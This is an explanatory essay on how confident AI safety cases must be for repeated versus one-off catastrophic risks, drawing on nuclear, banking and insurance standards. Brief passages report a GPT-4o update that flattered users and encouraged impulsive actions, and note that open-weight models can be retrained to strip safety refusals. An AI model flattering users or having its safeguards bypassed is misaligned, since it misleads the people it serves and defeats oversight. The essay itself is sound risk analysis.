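# Confidence levels in AI safety cases for repeated risks and for one-time catastrophes

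## The question and the terms

A safety case is a document in which a developer or operator argues, step by step and from evidence, that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose. Operators in nuclear power and aviation have long written safety cases, and researchers, governments and AI companies now want them for the most capable AI models. Whoever uses a safety case to approve or refuse a system must decide how confident they need to be that the system is safe enough. The answer may depend on the kind of harm. An AI system can fail repeatedly in small ways, causing a total amount of harm that people can forecast and plan for. It might also fail once, on a scale that leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

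In a hypothetical repeated risk, people use a system a million times a year, and each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. In a hypothetical one-time catastrophe, a single event that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. Multiplying probability by deaths gives one expected death a year in both cases.

| | A million independent uses a year | One possible event |
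|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without deaths | about 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Standard deviation of the yearly toll | 1 | 1,000 |
| Toll over a century | 80 to 120, in about 95 centuries out of 100 | none, in 9,999 centuries out of 10,000; otherwise a million or more |

With the million separate uses, fewer than two years in a hundred have more than three deaths, and the total over a century is close to a hundred. This is a diversifiable risk, meaning that it consists of many nearly independent losses whose total is predictable. The single event is a one-shot risk, a loss so large or irreversible that no later trials can offset it or let anyone learn from it. It also averages one death a year, but in any actual year either no one dies or there is a disaster.

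People also learn much more from experience with the separate uses than with the single event. Suppose the true probability is ten times the estimate. With the separate uses, about ten people die in the first year instead of one, and somebody investigates. With the single event, 999 centuries in 1,000 still pass without a death, so nobody notices the error.

If each use endangers a different person, every individual faces the same one-in-a-million danger in both cases, and the only difference is whether their risks are correlated. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) gives an example with two people, one with a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the other with a 1 in 4 chance. The expected number of deaths is three quarters however the two risks are related. Both people die 1 time in 8 if the risks are independent, 2 times in 8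 if they are as closely correlated as those odds allow, and never if the risks are arranged so that they don't coincide. The paper proves that, for two people, more correlation always makes the death toll more variable and more catastrophic while leaving the average unchanged.

### Two numbers in one claim

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope of use within which they hold. An objective can be numerical. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 1 in 10 million per year. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, include a threshold in the definition itself. The estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during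 a set period of deployment must be below, for example, 0.1%. Both figures are only examples, but if the deployment lasts a year they differ by a factor of ten thousand, which suggests how unsettled the choice of threshold is. Such a figure is a tolerated failure probability, the highest chance of a given harm that a decision-maker accepts per use, per year or per system.

An estimate of a failure probability can be wrong, so a second figure is needed to express how confident one is in it. Take the statement that a system's failure probability is "at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence". The 1 in 10,000 concerns the system. The 95% is the confidence level, which is how sure one is that the true failure probability is no higher than claimed. The remaining 5% is doubt. Each figure can be chosen without changing the other, so the claim could instead have been 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence,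 or 1 in a million with 95%. Neither figure indicates how far the true probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 if the claim is false. It could be 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 2.

Safety documents shift between two meanings of "confidence". In classical statistics, it describes a procedure. If a method yields 95% upper limits, then over many uses at least 95% of those limits will be at or above the true value. The other meaning is a person's degree of belief that a particular claim is true, given everything they know. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses the word in this second sense throughout.

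Suppose software that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. If its true failure probability were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 1%. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) therefore gives 99% confidence that the probability is below 1 in 1,000. Someone who began by thinking every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely would also end up 99% convinced, so here the test's confidence level matches that person's degree of belief. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. A person who doubts either assumption should be less than 99% confident, and the test doesn't determine how much less. Confidence concerns uncertainty in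 our beliefs about the world, such as whether our figure for the fault rate is right, which the paper distinguishes from uncertainty in the world, such as which demand will trigger a fault.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the same distinction with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, and that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add that the prediction deserves 95% confidence. That figure comes from a long record of sunny and rainy days, while a developer who forecasts that a new model will not cause a catastrophe has no comparable record and has to rely on judgement for the figure.

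Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk at all, and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker claim with more confidence. British regulators faced this choice in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement for the software in its primary protection system was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of 1 in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis.

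A safety margin, which serves a similar purpose, is the gap deliberately left between the estimated risk or capability and the level that would be unacceptable. An engineer with good evidence for 1 failure in 100,000 may claim only 1 in 1,000, so that the claim still holds if the estimate is moderately wrong. For AI models, the margin is often in capability. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues leaves room for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements use up this margin, the developer must write a new case.

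Official guidance has covered the probability of failure in much more depth than confidence in that probability. British safety regulation has long been based on the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A study group on computers in the nuclear industry proposed a second principle, that one should be as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP) that the claimed level of risk is true. Bloomfield and colleagues reported in 2007 that nobody had adopted ACARP, and Bishop and colleagues reported the same in 2011. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into levels by their probability of failure, but it contained nothing on how sure an assessor must be that a system belongs in its level.

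### What "cannot be averaged out" covers

People who think catastrophic AI risk deserves a stricter standard often say that the risk cannot be averaged out. This phrase conflates severity, irreversibility, and correlation between failures, each of which can occur without the others.

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion until the company paused the service. The confirmation rule dated from the fleet's early days and had worked well in smaller outages. Engineers call this kind of correlated failure a common-cause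 failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a flaw or a trigger. This one caused delays, and the city recovered, but the next trigger could be worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

A failure can be severe without being correlated with other failures. Buhl and colleagues warn that future systems may be able to help users produce biological weapons. If one user among hundreds of millions succeeded, the harm could be enormous even if every other conversation that day was harmless. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or serious disruption of the social and political order.

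The clearest AI example of irreversibility is publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can then copy and alter the model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models this way. The *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their safety refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. How much this matters depends on the model, since releasing a weak one is just as permanent but does little harm.

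One case for comparison is the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. It made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it launched the update because automated evaluations and small-scale user trials had looked good, despite some expert testers' misgivings. The flaw reached users at the same time, so the failures were highly correlated. But OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

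How confident a company must be before launch depends partly on whether it can withdraw the system. If it can, it may reasonably launch with moderate confidence and watch what happens, provided the harm in the meantime is bearable. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a company has to be confident before it releases them.

Insurers already distinguish between how large a loss is and how correlated it is with other losses when they decide what they can cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, but not an upstream fault that causes a thousand losses at once. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS,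 likewise argues that reliance on a few models means a single failure could hit thousands of unrelated policyholders together.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) separates irreversibility from severity in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* and proposes a different precautionary principle for each. When harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. They should take special precautions against the worst case when harm is catastrophic. He limits both principles because regulation can itself cause irreversible harm, and removing a worst case sometimes creates more serious problems than it solves.

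### The possible answers

Suppose a decision-maker accepts the million separate uses from the opening example based on 95% confidence that each use has at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. What should the same person demand before accepting the risk of the single event that could kill a million people?

One answer is to require the same standard for both risks, one in a million with 95% confidence. Both amount to one expected death a year, and Bernard and colleagues call expected fatalities perhaps the most common measure of social risk. On this view, a death counts equally whether it comes alone or with a million others, and a regulator who pays extra to prevent deaths that happen together will save fewer lives on average with the same budget. The economists say it is not obvious that society should be averse to catastrophe as such, but they also note that the measure omits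 some concerns, including the wish to avoid very large accidents.

Another answer is to keep the 95% confidence level and lower the tolerated probability, perhaps to one in a hundred million. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for more extreme harms. They borrow a risk matrix from aviation, which sets five levels of likelihood against five of severity and requires worse outcomes to be rarer. They argue that a total loss of human control over the future should have a much lower threshold than an accident that kills between 10 and 100 people. This approach puts all the extra caution into the probability threshold, which can become too low for the evidence to support. Some flight-critical aircraft electronics must meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can convincingly claim high confidence that such demanding requirements are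 met.

A regulator can instead keep the limit at one in a million and require 99.9% confidence that it is met. Barrett and colleagues hold that the required confidence must rise with the stakes, and that a lower level, supported by less work, can be acceptable for less dangerous systems. Bloomfield and colleagues noticed that safety engineers also seem to expect higher confidence for the more demanding levels of IEC 61508, though the standard does not require it. The opening example gives a reason to require higher confidence for the single event. If the 95% claim about the separate uses is false, deaths soon expose the error, whereas an error in the claim about the single event would probably go unnoticed until the event happened. A regulator can also tighten both the probability limit and the confidence level.

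The last answer is to set no numerical confidence level where nobody can support one. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to rely on broad qualitative objectives or on thresholds for what a model can do, as company frameworks already did in 2024. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of a safety case, found it hard, and left open whether practical methods could ever reach the very high confidence that catastrophic harms would require. An invented 99.9% may well be worse than an honest description of the evidence. Still, someone has to approve or refuse the system, and approval implies that confidence was high enough. Bishop and colleagues recount that at Sizewell B it was unclear how confident the assessors were in the final figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be before signing.

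## How correlation limits the pooling of risks

The million uses in the opening example were fully independent, while the single event killed everyone at once. Real AI deployments fall between these extremes because copies of a model share its weights and flaws. Even a small correlation between their failures can remove most of the benefit of pooling risk across many uses.

### Averaging correlated losses

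Consider n losses that each have variance σ², a measure of how far a loss tends to stray from its mean. Every pair of losses has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

σ²/n + ρσ²(n−1)/n = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

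As n grows, (1−ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same. The variance of the average therefore never falls below ρσ², however many losses a company or an insurer pools.

An average of m independent losses has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of independent units:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The average loss across a million deployments with a correlation of 0.01 is about as predictable as the average loss across 100 independent deployments (1,000,000 / 10,001 ≈ 100).

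| Deployments | Effective number, ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

As n grows, the effective number levels off at 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.01, expanding from 10,000 deployments to a million raises a company's effective number by only about one. Halving the correlation, perhaps by using models with different flaws, would roughly double the effective number.

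A correlation of 0.01 is large for rare failures. Suppose the million uses share a flaw that surfaces in one year out of 10,000. In that year each use has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone, and in all other years nobody dies. Each use still has an average risk of one in a million, and the expected toll is still one death a year. The correlation between any two uses is 0.01. But the deaths now come about ten thousand at a time, and the standard deviation of the yearly toll is 100 instead of 1. With a correlation of exactly 1, the effective number is 1 and the million uses become the single event that kills a million people.

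### The one-factor model

Variance is a poor measure of how bad the worst years can be when failures are rare and correlated. Banks have the same problem with loans, since a recession can make many borrowers default together. Their regulators use a simple model to estimate how many would default together.

*A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) gives an example with three states of the economy. A borrower defaults with probability 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. These states have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the borrower's overall chance of default is 1.1%. If a bank makes 100,000 such loans, the borrowers' individual luck cancels out, and about 2,000 default in a recession, 1,000 in ordinary times and 400 in an expansion. The bank can predict its losses closely once it knows the state of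 the economy, but making more loans doesn't help it predict that state. Gordy proves more generally that as each loan's share of the portfolio shrinks towards zero, only the shared conditions still affect the loss rate.

Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, replaces the three states with a continuous scale. Each borrower has a score that represents the value of their assets:

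X = √ρ · Y + √(1−ρ) · Z

Y is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any two borrowers' scores then have correlation ρ. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold c. To give every borrower an average default probability p, the modeller sets c = N⁻¹(p), where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 1%, the threshold is −2.326.

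The next step is to hold the economy fixed. For a given Y, a borrower defaults if Z is below (c − √ρ · Y) / √(1−ρ), which has probability

N[(c − √ρ · Y) / √(1−ρ)]

Given Y, borrowers default independently, so in a large portfolio this probability is also the share who default. Y falls below −3.090 in one year out of a thousand. At Y = −3.090 and with ρ = 0.2, the expression in brackets is (−2.326 + 0.447 × 3.090) / 0.894 = −1.056, so the share who default is N(−1.056), or about 14.6%.

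The same calculation works for a fleet of AI systems, with a system's failure in place of a default and a shared condition, such as a faulty update or a newly published attack, in place of the economy. The average failure rate is 1% throughout the table.

| | Independent | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share failing in the median year | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Exceeded in 1 year out of 200 | 1% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
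| Exceeded in 1 year out of 1,000 | 1% | 4.1% | 14.6% |
| Exceeded in 1 year out of 10,000 | 1% | 5.3% | 22.9% |

With ρ = 0.2, the median year has half the average number of failures. Someone who judged the fleet by a few ordinary years would think it safer than it is.

These correlations come from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives 4% for revolving consumer credit, 15% for home mortgages and between 12% and 24% for large companies. Its formula gives about 19% for a large company with a 1% chance of default. For AI, the figure would have to come from studies of how often systems fail together.

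The ρ in this model is the correlation between the underlying scores, which is higher than the correlation between failures. At a 1% failure rate, a score correlation of 0.2 produces a failure correlation of about 0.024. By the earlier formula, the yearly failure rate of even a huge fleet then varies as much as that of about 41 independent systems, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the rate followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, 5.8% of systems would fail in a one-in-a-thousand year, far below the model's 14.6%.

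Vasicek found the same problem in his own example, with a 1% default rate and a correlation of 0.4. To limit its chance of failing to 1 in 1,000, a lender would need capital to cover 11.0 standard deviations of loss, compared with 3.1 if losses followed a bell curve. The gap is wider when defaults are rarer. If the default rate is 0.1% and the lender accepts only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the figures are 31.8 and 3.7.

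Gordy calls the assumption of a single shared factor "empirically untenable". A bank that lends in both America and Europe is exposed to two business cycles, and it gains some protection because they don't fully coincide. The Basel Committee accepted the assumption because it wanted the capital required for a loan to depend only on that loan. It thought that tailoring the requirement to each bank's whole portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. However, when Vasicek simulated a real bank's portfolio of 479 loans with fourteen shared factors, the one-factor formula still fitted the worst losses reasonably well.

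But that simulation also assumed a model of how the factors behave, and no bank has a thousand years of records to check a one-in-a-thousand year against. An AI developer has much less data than a bank. The model is more useful for showing how quickly correlation worsens the bad years than for estimating exactly how bad they are.

### The confidence levels that regulators chose

Banks treat the losses they expect in an average year as a cost of business, which they cover through interest and provisions, and they hold capital for worse years. A bank could in theory lose every loan it has made, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision considers it economically inefficient to hold capital against such an unlikely event. It therefore chose a confidence level of 99.9% over one year, meaning that a bank's losses should exceed its capital once in a thousand years on average.

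The committee concedes that this "might seem rather high" but gives three reasons for it. Tier 2 capital, which counts towards the requirement, absorbs losses less well than the rest of the capital that counts. Banks also make errors when they estimate default rates and losses, and the model itself may be wrong.

The 99.9% that regulators call a confidence level mainly sets a tolerated probability of failure. If the model is right, the bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running out of capital in a year. The committee dealt with its doubts about the estimates by demanding more capital. It did not separately state how sure a supervisor should be that the true chance of failure is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

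The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, requires insurers to hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5% probability of meeting their obligations over the next year. An insurer that only just complies may expect ruin once in 200 years, five times as often as the Basel standard allows for a bank. The European Union says it chose this requirement to promote good risk management, to match existing industry practice, and to give policyholders "reasonable assurance" of payment.

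So one figure was set partly to allow for poor estimates, and the other partly to follow existing custom. Neither comes from a published calculation of how much harm a failure would do. Both apply to each firm separately. If 1,000 banks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, an average of one fails per year. But the model assumes that all their losses depend on the same economy, so many of the failures would happen in the same years.

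A regulator who applied the 99.9% banking standard to AI catastrophes would be accepting a nearly 10% chance of one over a century. That risk may be tolerable for a bank, because a government can compensate its customers, but nobody could compensate for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population.

### What a quantile ignores

Both standards are based on value at risk, the loss that a firm has a chosen probability of not exceeding. It is a quantile of the distribution of losses. Value at risk at 99.9% is the loss at which the worst 0.1% of outcomes begins, and the size of the losses beyond that point does not affect it.

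Two AI systems might each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The disaster would kill 100 people in one case and a million in the other. For each system, the chance that nobody dies is 99.95%, so value at risk at the 99.9% confidence level is zero for both.

Expected shortfall is the average loss across the worst outcomes, here the worst 0.1%. Disasters make up half of those outcomes, so the expected shortfall is 50 deaths for one system and 500,000 for the other. Gordy considers expected shortfall more robust than value at risk, which does not measure the size of the loss once capital runs out. He adds that a public insurer of bank deposits should care even more about the expected loss beyond the bank's capital, because the insurer pays it. The public is in a similar position when an AI developer causes more harm than it can compensate for.

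*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have, including that the measured risk of a combination should never exceed the sum of the measured risks of its parts. Value at risk can violate this. If three independent systems each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100 people, each has a value at risk of zero at the 99.9% level. Together they have about a 0.15% chance of at least one disaster, so their combined value at risk is 100 deaths. A regulator using this measure would therefore pass each system individually but not all three together.

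A rule that limits the chance of catastrophe to 0.1% has the same flaw, because it treats all outcomes bad enough to count as catastrophes alike. Setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, partly fixes this. Using expected shortfall would fix it more fully, but the regulator would then need to estimate how bad the worst outcomes are, and for AI those estimates have the least evidence behind them.

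### How insurers treat AI

Correlation determines how much capital an insurer must hold. Suppose an insurer sells a million policies to companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance of a claim in the coming year, and its premiums cover the 10,000 claims it expects. If the claims are independent, the 99.5% standard requires enough capital to pay about 260 more. If they follow the one-factor model with ρ = 0.2, it requires enough to pay about 85,000 more. Each customer's chance of a claim is 1% in both cases, but few would pay a premium that covered the cost of that much extra capital.

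In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that large American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* describes W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of a product. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its proposed exclusion but wanted the option.

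Exclusions have since become common. A standard exclusion for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. In July, the organisation that drafts standard policy language for American insurers confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described the industry's growing interest that month. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was warning brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked their cover.

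John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad AI exclusions and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurers also have reasons other than correlation to exclude AI risks. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, AIG's stated concern is that generative AI is a far-reaching technology and that claims will probably increase, which could be true even if claims were independent. The clearest warning about simultaneous losses comes from Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a firm that arranges insurance but does not bear the losses itself. CSIS also stresses that insurers can't see how their customers use AI and that past losses provide little guidance. A chatbot's false promise cost Air Canada 812 Canadian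 dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Even if every claim were independent, an insurer would struggle to set a premium from that record.

Correlation matters most for developers whose models thousands of companies share. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, far less than the multibillion-dollar claims it faced. Specialist insurers offer policies to businesses that use AI, but cover each customer for at most $25 million to $50 million. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

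Governments have stepped in before when correlated losses were too large for private insurers. The United States created a backstop for nuclear accidents in 1957, through the Price-Anderson Act, and another for terrorism in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993, after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI. Private insurers would bear losses up to an industry-wide limit, and the federal government would cover certified catastrophic losses above it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to go further and require developers to buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must, partly because insurers would then scrutinise the developers' safety.

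CSIS itself notes a weakness in the nuclear comparison. America has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single local event. A flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator, so officials would find it harder to decide what counts as one catastrophe. A backstop could also weaken developers' incentives if they paid too little for it. And because it only moves money after the event, it lets a government spread financial losses over millions of taxpayers and several decades, but not deaths.

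### Risks that add up over many releases

Pooling makes repeated losses easier to bear because good luck in one place offsets bad luck in another. Nothing offsets an irreversible catastrophe, and each further exposure makes one more likely.

Suppose ten developers each release five models a year for five years, and each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 250 releases is

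1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%

After 1,000 releases, the total risk would be 9.5%. Each developer makes only 25 of the 250 releases, so it contributes a risk of about 0.25%. A developer that looked only at its own models would miss nine tenths of the risk from all 250, and one that looked only at its latest model would see a risk of 1 in 10,000.

If all 250 releases could fail only through one shared flaw, they would fail together or not at all, and the chance of a catastrophe would stay at 1 in 10,000. For a given risk per release, correlation thus makes at least one catastrophe less likely, even though it makes the number of failures harder to predict. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 2.5%, so a cautious regulator can use that sum without knowing how the risks are related.

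Confidence in a whole series of safety cases can also be lower than confidence in each one. Suppose each of the 250 safety cases supports its 1 in 10,000 claim with 95% confidence, in the sense of a well-calibrated degree of belief. Then about 12 or 13 of the claims will be false on average. If the errors are independent, at least one claim is almost certainly false, and a regulator would need about 99.98% confidence in each claim to be 95% confident that all of them are true. If the cases all depend on one method of evaluation, the claims may instead be either all true or all false. The regulator could then be 95% confident in the whole set, with a 5% chance that every claim is wrong.

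This arithmetic is a reason to set a total budget, a limit on the combined risk from all releases and all developers, because a limit per release lets the total grow as developers release models more often. If the total had to stay within 0.25%, the lifetime limit that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed, each of the 250 releases could carry a risk of only 1 in 100,000.

A regulator who adopts a standing rule is deciding about a whole series of releases in advance. A rule that allows a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per release allows a total risk of 2.5% over the next 250. If 200 past releases have caused no catastrophe and those models are no longer in use, the danger they posed is over, and a developer might argue that the next release should be judged on its own risks and benefits. That argument is sound for a single decision in isolation. The regulator can account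 for it by counting only future risk against the budget and revising the budget as evidence comes in.

Another difficulty is that the budget should count how much a release changes the total risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk of the model alone. A model slightly better than those already on the market may add little risk, and a safer model that replaces a more dangerous one may reduce the total. Someone would then have to divide the budget among competing developers, each of which has a reason to understate the risk it adds.

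Even an annual risk budget adds up without limit unless it shrinks fast enough over time. A budget of 0.1% in the first year that halves every year afterwards would never total more than 0.2%. But after ten years it would allow the whole industry an annual risk of only about 1 in a million, and regulators would need evidence strong enough to show that the risk was that low.

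## Why doubt about an estimate counts as risk

A regulator with a risk budget must decide how much of it an uncertain claim uses up. Suppose a developer claims with 95% confidence that a system's chance of failure is no more than 1 in 10,000. If confidence is a degree of belief, there is a 5% chance that the system is more dangerous than the developer claims. The regulator should count that chance against the budget too, rather than enter only the 1 in 10,000 and treat the 95% as a remark about the quality of the evidence.

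### The conservative bound

In their 2011 paper on software claims, Bishop and colleagues worked out the most that this doubt can add. Let p be the system's unknown probability of failing on one use. An expert believes with confidence 1 − x that p is at most y, and so has doubt x. The expert's overall probability that the next use fails is a weighted average:

(1 − x) × (average p if the claim is true) + x × (average p if the claim is false)

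If the claim is true, the average can't exceed y. If it is false, the expert has not said how high p might be, so the only safe limit is 1. The chance of failure on the next use is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

For 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001. The bound is then 0.050095, or about 5%, which is about 500 times the claimed figure.

Suppose instead that the total must stay within 1 in 10,000, and the expert offers a claim ten times as strong, 1 in 100,000. Solving for x gives (0.0001 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.00001), or about 0.00009, so the expert needs about 99.991% confidence. Even a claim that the system never fails would need 99.99% confidence. x and y are interchangeable in the formula, and the total can't be smaller than either.

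Some of the reasoning about the Sizewell B reactor appears to have ignored this. Bishop and colleagues recall an argument that, because people were reasonably confident the software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as the true figure. Under the bound, 1 in 1,000 is justified only if they were 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 claim, and the experts had not agreed on that claim.

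By this measure, a regulator gains almost nothing from a stricter probability limit at the same confidence level. At 95% confidence, tightening the limit for the single event that could kill a million people from one in a million to one in a hundred million lowers the bound from 5.0001% to 5.000001%. Keeping the limit at one in a million and raising confidence to 99.9% lowers the bound to about 0.1%.

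### Capping the worst case

People who doubt that an aircraft meets a limit of one crash in a billion flights do not usually expect it to crash on its first flight. Assuming that it is certain to crash if it exceeds the limit therefore looks too pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues agreed in 2011 that the resulting bound was too conservative to be useful when an expert had only prior beliefs and no record of safe operation.

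*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces the 1 with a cap, c, the highest failure probability that an assessor considers possible if the main claim is false. The bound becomes (1 − x)y + xc. The second row of this table is the paper's example, and the other rows change one figure at a time.

| Main claim | Confidence in it | Cap if it is false | Bound for the next use |
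|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99% | none | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The cap lowers the bound a thousandfold, but the bound is still ten thousand times the main claim. Proving a stronger main claim doesn't help with early risk, because almost all of that risk comes from x times c.

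An assessor also needs evidence for the cap. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions two expensive, carefully verified systems that were very unreliable. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A cap of 1 in 1,000 would have been wrong both times. Suppose that when the main claim is wrong, the cap in the second row has a 1% chance of being wrong too, and that failure could then be certain. The bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

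*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) explains why regulators are right to welcome "backup" claims. If engineers had truly proved a limit of 1 in 10 million, a separate argument for 1 in 10,000 would add nothing. But the proof may be wrong, and the weaker claim would then still bound the risk. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) finds that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the early bound.

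An AI developer might claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and add a backup claim that monitoring would stop most attempts if the model could help. The backup claim lowers the bound on risk only if it could still be true despite the mistake behind the main claim. If the developer designed the monitoring based on the same faulty test of the model's abilities, both claims could be false.

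Regulators still tend to treat an accepted claim as simply true. In the slides for their 2024 talk, Bishop and colleagues suggest this is partly because it is simpler and partly because nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives". They add that people who accept a low probability of accidents are often uneasy about uncertainty in that probability.

### When the safety argument may be flawed

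A cap is especially hard to justify for a catastrophe that has never happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some global catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

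Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The formula resembles the capped bound, but here "not A" means that the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion, so P(X | not A) may be very small.

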